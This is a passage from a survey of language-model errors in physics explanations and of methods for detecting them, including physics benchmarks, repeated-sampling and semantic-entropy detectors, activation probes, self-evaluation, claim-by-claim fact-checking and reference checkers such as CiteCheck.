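The kinds of error also change as models improve. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), which tests models on quantum field theory, reports that weaker models mostly make conceptual errors, while stronger ones usually apply the right physics. The stronger models still miscalculate, give a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question needs, or answer a different question.

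*PHYRD* (2026), which tests models on reproducing and extending results in theoretical physics, reports error counts that fit this pattern. When extending results without tools, GPT-5.6-Sol made 21 errors, only two of them conceptual. Nine were calculation mistakes, seven were incomplete answers and three were gaps in the derivation. Kimi K2.6 made 82 errors under the same conditions, 25 of them conceptual. These counts show the mix of errors but don't measure how likely an answer is to be wrong.

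### What a final answer leaves out

These tests mostly grade final answers to well-defined questions. As the muon example showed, an explanation can reach the right conclusion and still give a wrong measured value, ignore a condition or cite an invented reference.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke et al., 2026) tests much more of the work of research. It has 56 tasks, which 42 physicists made from their own research. The model gets instructions like those a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and must find the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. A program checks the numbers, and a model judge checks the paper and the record of the work against requirements written mainly by the physicist who set the task. To pass, a model must get all the numbers right and meet every essential requirement.

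The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27.4%. It got all the numbers right in 77 attempts, but 31 of these failed an essential requirement. Gemini 4 Argon got the numbers right in 53 attempts but passed only 14. Research with correct numbers was therefore often unacceptable as a whole.

Physicists then reviewed all 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort setting. They concluded that nine had failed unfairly, which raised its pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. They sorted the problems by kind, and one attempt could have several:

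| Problem | Share of 143 failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Reasoning not rigorous enough | 48% |
| Poor physical intuition in making decisions | 34% |
| Weak use of the literature | 27% |
| Instructions missed or misunderstood | 26% |

Plain physics mistakes, such as a wrong calculation or a misunderstood concept, were less common. One recurring failure of rigor was a check that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result, so it could not expose the error. In the literature category, models missed key papers or did not support their arguments with references. You and colleagues count failed papers, so their figures do not give the share of individual statements that were false. Writing a new paper is also much harder than explaining known physics.

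### Explanations graded by physicists

Few studies have had physicists grade whole explanations. Those described below do not report how often current models make each kind of false claim, but they do show which errors a score based on final answers can miss.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems on 67 questions about cuprates, copper-based materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Specialists graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for balance, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence. The grades don't measure how many statements are false, and they cover systems from December 2024 rather than current ones.

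According to the specialists, the systems did well on questions with a definite numerical answer and worse on those where researchers had changed their minds or never agreed. In one answer about how electrons pair in some cuprates, a system cited early evidence without mentioning later work that had revised the conclusion. A reader who checked the citation would have found a real paper that supported the claim. Some answers cited papers about unrelated materials, and the systems often presented speculation as settled.

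*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting errors by type. The researchers gave three models a 21-question multiple-choice test on relative motion that had never been online. Many of the questions included drawings, and each model answered every question 30 times. The researchers read all 1,890 responses, including those with the right answer, and recorded whether each one described the picture correctly, used the right physics and chose the option that its reasoning supported.

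Gemini 3 Flash answered 97% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 89%, compared with 62% for first-year physics students. GPT-5.2 scored 73% with its reasoning mode off and 85% to 86% with it on. Most errors came from misreading the drawings, and Gemini 3 Flash made essentially no errors in the physics itself. All three models now have successors.

One question concerns a drone that flies straight across a river while a boat moves along it. If the drone flies at 4 m/s and the boat moves at 3 m/s, the drone's speed relative to the boat is √(4² + 3²) = 5 m/s. The drone always looks faster from the boat than from the bank, whatever the two speeds are. In all 30 attempts, GPT-5.2 misread the drone's direction and so answered that it was impossible to tell without knowing the speeds. In some attempts, Gemini 3 Pro added its own assumption that boats are generally slower than drones.

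Correct answers often came with false descriptions. On a question about liquid in a container on a frictionless slope, both Gemini models chose the right option all 30 times each, but Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 responses and Pro in 25. The misreading affected only one of the wrong options, so it did not lower the score. A student who read one of these explanations would still have learned something false.

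Open-ended answers are harder to grade because specialists often disagree. *MAASAI* (2026) describes an AI system for analyzing astronomical data. Astronomers mostly gave the system's answers favorable scores for scientific correctness. Their scores often differed by no more than one point, but agreement corrected for chance was generally low, so one astronomer's grade is weak evidence of an answer's quality.

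Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, used model judges to grade answers to 250 questions written by specialists in inertial confinement fusion, which uses powerful drivers such as lasers to compress and heat fuel. The models answered without web search. The judges found serious errors, such as a wrong equation or wrong units, in 58% to 71% of numerical answers, depending on the model. This is far worse than GPT-6 Astra's result on the 50 unpublished problems, but the tests differ in many ways. The models were weaker (the best was Claude Sonnet 5), and many questions left the choice of equation to the model, which could lose marks for choosing a different but defensible one. The researchers checked 30 of the judges' decisions and agreed with all of them, but they did not re-examine the whole test as Ansari and colleagues did.

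About 29% of the questions ask for reasoning in words, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 71.2 out of 100 on these. The scoring gives 60% of the marks for including the required points, 25% for factual correctness, 10% for explaining causes and 5% for relevance. An answer that covered half of the required points and contained no false statements could score 0.5 × 60 + 25 + 10 + 5 = 70, so the 28.8 points the model lost do not measure how much of what it wrote was false.

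## Can errors be detected without an outside source?

The error rates in the previous section come from comparing models' answers with known correct ones. Someone who asks a new question has no answer key and may not have a reliable source, so researchers have looked for signs of error in the model itself. A program can compare several answers to the same question, read the numbers that the model computes as it writes, or ask the model whether its answer is right. Readers can also judge an explanation by what they already know.

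### Comparing repeated answers

Because the program picks each token partly at random, a model can answer the same question differently each time. Its answers should agree on facts it has learned well and vary where it is guessing. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this idea to detect errors from the model's text alone.

The model writes the answer to be checked and then 20 more to the same prompt. A language model takes each sentence of the first answer and decides, for each of the other 20, whether that answer supports it. The sentence's score is

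score = (answers that do not support the sentence) / 20.

If 17 of 20 new versions of the muon explanation do not support the sentence that cites Halvorsen and Petrescu, that sentence scores 0.85, which marks it as suspicious. If all 20 repeat the false claim that a muon lives for 2.2 nanoseconds, that claim scores 0.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 biographical passages written by GPT-3, a much older model. Human annotators found something false in 73% of the sentences. When the detector ranked sentences from most to least suspicious, its average precision was about 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a random order. An outside source still improved the results: the detector's correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86 when it compared each sentence with the opening of the person's Wikipedia article instead of the 20 extra answers.

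A single sentence can mix true and false claims, as in the muon example, where one sentence gives the right mass ratio but the wrong power law. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski et al., 2025) splits the text into single facts and scores each by the share of extra answers that lack it. This detected errors about as accurately as scoring whole sentences, but the results were more useful for correcting the text. Compared with correction without a list, a list of suspicious facts helped a model raise the factual content by 35%, while a list of suspicious sentences raised it by 8%.

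### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reduce the disagreement between answers to one number. Their program samples ten answers to a question. A language model then groups answers that imply each other, so that "2.2 microseconds" and "2.2 × 10⁻⁶ seconds" count as the same answer. The semantic entropy is

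SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of the meaning shared by group c, and the sum runs over all groups. The program estimates P(c) from the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group. If it cannot see those probabilities, it can use the share of answers in each group, which works about as well.

Suppose a model gives the year of a paper as 2017 five times, 2018 three times and 2019 twice. The entropy of these answers is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers matched and ln 10, or 2.30, if they were all different.

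Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of older models and tests, compared with 0.691 for entropy that counts every wording as a different answer. For longer texts, the program splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer. The model then answers them several times, and the program measures how much the answers differ.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that might change if the model tried again. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training text contained a common misconception or because its reasoning fails systematically.

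### Errors that stay the same

GPT-5.1, which now has several successors, made some basic physics errors with complete consistency. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave the model 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a standard test of mechanics concepts, and 26 from a similar test on electricity and magnetism. The model answered each five-option multiple-choice question 100 times, with no memory of earlier attempts. It was right in 76.25% of the mechanics trials and 57.12% of the electricity and magnetism trials.

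On two mechanics questions, the model chose the same wrong option all 100 times. The table shows the entropy of answer patterns like those in the results, calculated from the share of answers for each option.

| Answers to one question in 100 trials | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All 100 right | 0 |
| All 100 the same wrong option | 0 |
| 98 right, 2 for one wrong option | 0.098 |
| 87 for one wrong option, 13 for another | 0.386 |
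| 50 right, 50 for one wrong option | 0.693 |

Repeated sampling can detect errors that vary between samples, but it misses those the model repeats consistently, because a unanimous wrong answer has zero entropy, just as a unanimous correct one does. Thirteen questions had zero entropy, but only 11, all in mechanics, had 100 correct answers each, so the model was wrong every time on the other two. On one electricity and magnetism question, it was never right and chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Even if its other answers were spread evenly over the remaining wrong options, the entropy would be at most 0.53, which is lower than for a question the model gets right half the time.

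The questions were screenshots, so the model may have made some of the errors by misreading the images, as GPT-5.2 did in its answers about the drone and the boat. This makes the percentages a poor measure of the model's knowledge of physics. But sampling would also miss a misreading that recurs in every sample.

Larger models may not solve this problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, count an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. They tested nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If newer models follow this pattern, sampling will miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

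A different model can sometimes expose an error that the first model makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But agreement between models doesn't prove an answer correct either, since the three models in Schwartz's project sometimes missed the same terms.

### Reading a model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input and estimates whether a statement is false.

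Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and references in long answers. They first had models write thousands of detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then labeled each name, date or reference as supported or not. The simplest probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), with x = w·h + b,

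for every token. Here h is the list of activations from a layer near the end of the model, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for tokens in unsupported details and low elsewhere. If x is 2, p is 0.88, and if x is −2, p is 0.12. A whole name or date gets the highest p of any of its tokens, because often only part of it is wrong, such as the last digits of a year.

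The probe needs an outside source for its training labels, but not to check a new answer. The labels contain mistakes. In a test, the labeling system found 80.6% of the planted errors and also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version that also slightly adjusts the model reached 0.90 and caught 72% of the false details when set to flag 10% of the correct ones. In a text with 100 names, dates and references, five of them false, it would catch three or four of the false ones but also flag nine or ten correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. When they made a model abstain whenever the probe flagged something, they could not reduce hallucinations meaningfully without losing about half of the correct answers.

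These probes suit errors such as (d), the invented reference in the muon example, better than errors such as (b), the false power law, where everything mentioned is real and only the relation is wrong. But the two versions reached 0.86 and 0.88 on mathematics problems they were not trained on, so they may detect more than invented details.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it learned, not whether what it recalls is true. When a false answer comes from a strong association, its activations largely overlap with those of correct answers. The false power law could be such an error if it comes from the familiar formula in which only m² is visible.

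Simpler signals can also work better than probes. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), which tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, measures of how confidently a model chose its words detected errors better than probes in every model with more than 410 million parameters. Answer length may partly explain the conflict with Obeso and colleagues, whose probes had their clearest advantage on long texts. On short trivia answers by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, a simple measure of uncertainty about the next token scored 0.94 and the simple probe 0.92.

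A probe also needs access to activations, which users of commercial models normally do not have. They could instead run the text through an open model that has a probe. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, this usually lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04, but all the probes did worse on text from larger models. A small open model might therefore be poor at detecting errors in text from a leading commercial one.

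### Asking the model to check itself

One way to look for errors without an outside source is to ask a model whether its own statement is true. How well this works depends partly on how much the model reasons before it replies. Kadotani and colleagues had older models change one keyword in true sentences to make them false, and then judge whether each version was true. GPT-4 Turbo caught 23.3% of its own false sentences when it answered directly, and still only 58.4% when it first reasoned step by step.

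In a method called P(True), the model is given several of its own answers to a question, followed by the one to check, and must choose between "true" and "false". The probability it assigns to "true" is the answer's score. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) reached an average AUROC of 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy, though it seemed to improve with model size.

Self-evaluation can also outperform comparing several answers. In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), which used models of only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, self-evaluation scored 0.688 and a comparison of five answers scored 0.638. Three of the six detectors, including semantic entropy, tended to give correct answers higher suspicion scores than wrong ones. A detector that works on one kind of model can therefore be misleading on another.

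Another option is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random and accurately reported low confidence.

According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100, so its stated confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. In one part of the test, where the evidence was buried, models from six companies stated a confidence of about 80 or more for 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%). Under a provisional rescoring that counted fewer answers as wrong, this share fell to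 about half.

A model's confidence can be far too high and still rank its answers usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling open problems in geometry, and then try 87 of them. The model was highly overconfident, but more often than not it had given a higher chance to a problem it solved than to one it did not. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a detector with a high AUROC can still give misleading probabilities.

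A model's activations may be a better guide to whether its answer is right than its stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies one pattern of activations that tracks whether an answer is right and another that tracks the model's stated confidence. The two patterns are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the first pattern made it four to seven times better calibrated. The weak relation between the patterns could explain why a probe can detect an error that the model denies when asked.

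### Comparing the detectors

Hu and colleagues compared several detectors on their questions about pairs of similar scientists, where a model often gives the wrong person even though it can state the relevant facts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, produced the answers. Tong and colleagues later added their own detector and more tests. The table gives AUROC values. "Facts known" means that the model had correctly answered separate questions about both facts.

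| Detector | Scientists, all questions | Scientists, facts known | TriviaQA (trivia) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.518 | 0.708 | 0.503 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.580 | 0.593 | 0.747 | 0.790 |
| SAPLMA, a probe | 0.657 | 0.671 | 0.840 | 0.719 |
| Keyword removal | 0.794 | 0.910 | 0.949 | 0.747 |
| Checker with the true profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 | – | – |

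On the full set of scientist questions, semantic entropy was hardly better than guessing at detecting errors. Hu and colleagues explain that the model was often confident when it was wrong, so its answers to the same question rarely differed in meaning. SAPLMA was the best of the three probes tested.

The checker in the last row had a large advantage because it received both scientists' true profiles after the model had answered. Hu and colleagues warn against treating this as an equal comparison. Still, the result shows that a suitable source can expose errors that are hard to detect from the model's own behavior. On GSM8K, where the same checker had no such profiles, it scored only 0.506. None of these figures come from a current leading model, so larger models may give different results.

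The detector by Tong and colleagues needs no outside evidence when it checks an answer. It removes the keyword that most affects the model's choice between two answers and measures how the model's preference changes. In one example, the model must choose the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but did not belong to the All-Stars. The correct answer is Rod Stewart, but the model chooses Eric Clapton, who did belong to the group. If the record label led to that mistake, removing it makes the model rely on the other clue and switch to Stewart. When the original answer is right, removing the clue behind it tends to leave the model with no clear preference. A classifier learns to distinguish these patterns.

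This method works best when one misleading association causes the error, which is why the score rises to 0.910 when the model knows both facts. It also needs a second candidate answer, which a language model has to generate for open questions. The method did worse on GSM8K, where errors can arise over many steps and another probe scored highest, at 0.806. A long physics derivation is more like a GSM8K problem than a choice between two names.

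Tong and colleagues conclude that different errors need different detectors. Sampling is suited to detecting unstable reasoning, keyword removal to detecting errors caused by a misleading clue, and outside evidence to detecting a false fact the model has firmly learned. Combining detectors can help, and one combination that included keyword removal scored 0.821 on GSM8K. But the two sampling methods gave very different results on the same problems, so the way a program compares answers also matters.

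Tan and colleagues separate the two kinds of error directly. The table shows the range of AUROC values for four models on the SciQ science questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.88 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.76 | 0.53–0.66 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Probes on two models | 0.89–0.94 | 0.81–0.87 |

The researchers chose self-consistent errors, so semantic entropy was almost bound to score low. These errors have entropy close to zero, and many correct answers have entropy at least as high. P(True) and the probes also did worse, which is more informative because neither relies on disagreement between answers. Adding a probe on a second model that reads the first model's answer recovered part of the loss (last row).

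### Can readers spot the errors?

Deutsch and Oca also asked 38 engineering students to judge four of GPT-5.1's solutions. In the survey, the students saw each question with the model's answer and a short explanation, and were told not to use AI tools.

| Solution | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
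| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted 6 of 76 wrong solutions (7.9%) and rejected 16 of 76 correct ones (21.1%). They were therefore better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, although some of the paper's wording suggests the opposite. As detectors of wrong solutions, they had an F1 score of 0.86.

Both wrong solutions came from questions on which GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer in most trials. The students therefore caught errors that repeated sampling tends to miss. However, they were a small group of volunteers from one university, and they judged only two wrong solutions on material they had studied. They were also asked directly whether each solution was correct, so they may have been more alert to errors than someone reading an explanation to learn from it.

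Students who used AI more often were less accurate (rank correlation −0.36). Those who were more confident in their ability to detect hallucinations also tended to do worse (−0.30), though this could be due to chance. In several of the six mistaken acceptances, the student was highly confident.

Readers are worse at detecting errors when they do not know the subject. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), 102 first- and second-year physics students rated the scientific accuracy of answers to three mechanics questions. All the answers from an early version of ChatGPT were wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading. The students rated the sample solution highest on the easy and medium questions, but on the hardest, a fluid dynamics problem unfamiliar to most of them, they rated one of ChatGPT's answers just as highly. They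 saw little difference in the quality of the language, so it did not help them identify the flawed answers.

Specialists can also misjudge an answer, as the physicists behind TheoPhysEval did when they first marked some of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers as wrong.

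## Checking claims and references against outside sources

A reader or a program can check an explanation by looking up its claims one at a time. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides the work into three steps: extract the claims, search for evidence on each, and decide whether each is true. This method can catch errors that a model repeats in every sample, but only if a suitable source exists and the search finds it.

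One origin of the procedure is FActScore, a 2023 method. *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani, 2025) describes how it breaks a text into short factual statements, which human annotators check against English Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports, so 16 supported statements out of 20 give a score of 0.8. A program can take over the search, ranking passages by how similar their embeddings are to the statement's. FActScore's developers tested it only on biographies, which consist mostly of facts that are easy to look up. Physics explanations also contain conditions, approximations and causal claims, which are harder to check this way.

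### From sentences to claims

A program can check a claim only if the claim makes sense on its own. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), a comparison of two ways to give a model research papers, sets out typical rules for splitting a text into claims. Under these rules, each claim contains one specific assertion, and nouns replace any pronouns that refer to earlier sentences. The program skips hedges and comments about the text itself.

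In the muon example, the last sentence says that Halvorsen and Petrescu "confirmed this". A search program can't check that until "this" is replaced with "the detectors at a muon collider record almost no background from the beam". Each claim must also keep its conditions, because dropping them can make a correct claim misleading. For example, synchrotron loss falls with the fourth power of the particle's mass at equal energy and radius, but it does not depend on the mass at equal speed and radius.

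The table shows what should happen to errors (a), (c) and (d) after splitting.

| Claim | What the search should find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A muon at rest lives on average for 2.2 nanoseconds | The Particle Data Group's value, 2.1969811 microseconds | Contradicted |
| (c) Muons emit little synchrotron radiation | The fourth-power law | Supported |
| (c) Detectors at a muon collider record almost no background from the beam | Estimates of about 100 million background particles per bunch crossing | Contradicted |
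| (d) The paper by Halvorsen and Petrescu exists | No matching record | Invented |
| (d) That paper confirms the low background | No paper to read | Not settled |

Error (a) is easy to search for, but the verdict depends on one word. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), which tests programs that check scientific claims, instructs the checking model to pay close attention to numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "approximately". The condition "at rest" also matters, because a passage that gives a lifetime of 0.1 seconds for a muon at 5 TeV does not contradict 2.2 microseconds for a muon at rest.

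Detecting error (c) depends more on the search. The original sentence begins with how little muons radiate, so a search for the whole sentence may return only passages about synchrotron radiation, which support its first half. A separate search for background at muon colliders is more likely to find passages about muon decays.

Splitting an explanation into claims also removes the links between them. In the exploding-projectile problem, the center-of-mass theorem and the description of the shell would each pass the check, even though the theorem does not apply to the landing places. The false power law (b) is easier to catch, since a passage that gives the fourth power would contradict it.

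### Supported, contradicted or not settled

Many checking programs use three verdicts, because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence about whether a claim is true. In *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), which covers biomedical text, the model judge must use only the evidence it receives and answer "unverifiable" if that evidence does not address the claim. A judge that filled such gaps from memory could repeat the error it was checking for.

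Claims with several parts need another rule. In both *Tracing the Cascade* and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), one contradicted part is enough to refute the whole claim. The second paper also requires evidence for every part before it counts a claim as supported. If a claim gives the muon's mass and lifetime but the passage gives only the mass, the claim is not settled under that rule. It would be partly supported under the rules in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, and a system with only two labels would have to label it unsupported. The same explanation can therefore get three different error rates from the same evidence.

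Verdicts also vary from run to run. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* repeated its check from scratch, and 10% to 14% of the verdicts changed. For an explanation with 20 claims, that would be two or three verdicts. Many of the changes canceled out, so the overall rates moved by at most four percentage points. Such a check is therefore better for comparing systems than for judging a single claim.

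Some programs leave the decision to a smaller, specialized model such as MiniCheck, which estimates the probability that a passage supports a claim. MiniCheck scored 0.987 in the previous section's comparison, where it had the scientists' true profiles. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) uses it in a longer procedure. A language model splits a scientific claim into facts of at most 25 words, and a program cuts the source document into overlapping pieces of about 420 characters. MiniCheck then scores each fact against selected pieces. A probability of 0.80 or more counts as supported and 0.25 or less as refuted, and web search helps with uncertain cases. A language model combines the results into a verdict on the original claim.

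The lower cutoff is risky because a passage can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. For example, a paragraph about magnets at a muon collider does not support the correct muon lifetime of 2.2 microseconds, so a program that treats low support as refutation could flag that true claim. Short pieces are also a problem for physics, because a piece of 420 characters is only about 70 words and may contain a formula without the assumptions behind it, which are in an earlier paragraph.

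### What web evidence adds

Ceccarelli and colleagues measured how much existing detectors improve when they can search the web. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, and 100 questions with answers from each of three collections. One detector was SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with several new ones. The researchers gave the model search results before it wrote the new answers, to make them more likely to be correct. For the other detector, they showed the model one, five or ten examples and then asked it whether an answer was factual. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with web evidence.

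| Detector | FactAlign | FactBench | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, similarity of meaning | 59 → 61 | 61 → 60 | 56 → 59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, test for contradictions | 67 → 67 | 64 → 69 | 67 → 71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, model asked to compare | 62 → 65 | 57 → 63 | 69 → 68 |
| Direct question, 1 example | 50 → 54 | 62 → 62 | 62 → 63 |
| Direct question, 5 examples | 57 → 55 | 53 → 64 | 56 → 59 |
| Direct question, 10 examples | 55 → 59 | 59 → 65 | 59 → 62 |

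Accuracy rose in 13 of the 18 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in three, with an average gain of just under three percentage points. One point corresponds to a single answer, so many of the differences could be due to chance. Even the best result, 71%, is modest when guessing would give about 50%.

The crude search read only the first page that Google returned, and some websites blocked it. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier systems, which are precise when evidence is available but get worse when the search misses it. The small gains are therefore a better measure of this search and this model than of outside evidence in general.

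### Detectors for materials science and biomedicine

*HalluMat* (Vangala, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) describes a hallucination detector for materials science. The detector first works without outside sources. It compares several answers to the same question, measures the model's uncertainty and looks for contradictions within an answer. If the results suggest that the answer is unreliable, it then searches sources such as Google Scholar and Wikipedia, ranks passages by meaning and keywords, and uses a language model to decide whether they imply the answer, contradict it or do neither.

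A third stage builds a graph of the individual facts, linking those with similar meanings, and treats facts with few links as suspicious. The program then combines the evidence into a reliability score. An answer scoring above 0.7 counts as correct, one below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and anything in between needs review.

The test data consist of 3,269 answers by Llama 2, a model from 2023, to 2,629 questions and 640 rewordings of them. The detector reached 82.2% accuracy, with a precision of 71.2% and a recall of 62.0%, so it missed more than a third of the cases it should have found. The paper lists 2,346 answers with a high level of hallucination, 872 with a medium level and 57 with a low one (six more in total than the 3,269 stated), so labeling every answer "high" would already be about 72% accurate, which makes the detector's accuracy less impressive.

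The labels are a weak guide to truth because they are based on how similar an answer's embedding is to that of a reference answer. A correct answer in different words can score low, while a sentence with "nanoseconds" in place of "microseconds" is almost identical to the true one. The order of the stages also means that the program may never run the search when the model repeats an error in every sample.

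KnowHD, a detector for biomedical hypotheses, always consults outside evidence. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, asked models to propose relations such as the effect of a chemical on a gene, and to explain their reasoning. KnowHD splits the reasoning into claims and looks for evidence in research abstracts, a knowledge graph or both. Its score is

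groundedness = (claims that the evidence fully supports) / (all claims).

GPT-4o-mini, an older model, was correct on 61.0% of chemical–gene relations when it had both kinds of source. Its accuracy was 72.8% among hypotheses with groundedness scores above 80%, so the score helped, but more than a quarter of these well-supported hypotheses were still wrong. In a separate test with 54 pairs of free-form hypotheses, specialists judged the higher-scoring one more likely to be true 59% of the time.

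The choice of knowledge base also changed the scores. When the model had used the graph to reason about chemicals and genes, the literature alone supported 51% of its claims, while the literature and the graph together supported 73%. The reasoning was the same in both cases, so a low score can result from checking claims against the wrong sources.

### Does the reference exist?

References are easier to check than most claims, because a failed search is evidence. If several indexes that cover most of the scientific literature have no record of a paper, the paper probably does not exist. But if a search finds no passage that mentions the background at a muon collider, a claim about that background remains unresolved.

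In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) built a checker on this principle and tested it on physics. They collected 982 real references from nine fields, including astrophysics, particle physics and quantum computing, and left 356 of them unchanged. GPT-4o-mini made small changes to another 300, such as a different year, author name or arXiv number, and kept the titles mostly intact. It rewrote the remaining 326 as nonexistent papers on plausible subjects. For example, it changed a real paper on the dark energy equation of state to "Temporal Dynamics of Quantum Gravitational Waves Using the HelioTrace Method", by Farnsworth and Qanzar.

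CiteCheck first separates a reference into title, authors, year and identifiers. It then looks for the closest real paper, if necessary in several places: arXiv, the publishers' registry Crossref, and the indexes Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. If these produce no reliable match, a language model searches the web. To compare titles, the program uses

similarity = 100 × (1 − d/L),

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other, and L is the length of the longer title. "Cosmic voids" has 12 characters and differs from "cosmic void" by one, so their similarity is 100 × (1 − 1/12), or about 92.

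A reference with a matching title can still have other details wrong, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares it with the record of the real paper and scores it from 0 to 10. Because the model works from this record, it doesn't have to rely on recall to judge whether the paper exists. A score of at least 7.25 is labelled "exact". A score from 1.25 up to 7.25 is labelled "minor", meaning the paper is real but some details are wrong, and a lower score is labelled "major", meaning the paper is invented.

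The researchers chose these thresholds using 190 references and tested them on the other 792. In the model's instructions, scores of 2 and 3 mean a different paper or heavy corruption, but the thresholds put these scores in the "minor" group because that worked best on the 190 references.

An invented title can also come with a genuine arXiv number. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Samar Ansari (2026) classified 100 false references in papers accepted by a leading AI conference: 66 were entirely invented, 27 had some wrong details, and four combined a real identifier with a different work. CiteCheck uses a second model call to review cases where an identifier leads to a real paper with a very different title.

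The table gives F1 scores for each label, multiplied by 100, and their average, macro-F1. The other methods simply ask a model to classify the reference.

| Method | Exact | Minor | Major | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, no search | 56.1 | 52.1 | 79.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT 5.4, web search | 73.0 | 61.8 | 83.9 | 73.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 65.7 | 58.2 | 82.1 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, web search | 77.5 | 74.3 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
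| Same, with 27 examples | 77.8 | 76.6 | 94.3 | 82.9 |
| CiteCheck | 86.1 | 81.7 | 98.3 | 88.7 |

Search alone raised GPT 5.4's score by more than ten points, which supports the view that missing knowledge causes many false references. CiteCheck scored almost six points higher than the best direct prompt. Without web search, its macro-F1 fell by 7.0 points to 81.7, slightly below that prompt's score. Khajavi and colleagues warn against crediting the scholarly indexes with the whole advantage. Removing the second review lowered CiteCheck's score by 4.0 points.

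### Why small errors are harder to catch

The invented reference in the muon example (d) should be easy to detect. A search for "Background-Free Detection at Multi-TeV Muon Rings" finds no paper with that title, and if it returns another paper on muon colliders, the authors and journal do not match either. A slightly corrupted reference is harder to detect because the search finds a real paper with the right title, and the program must then determine whether a small difference is an error.

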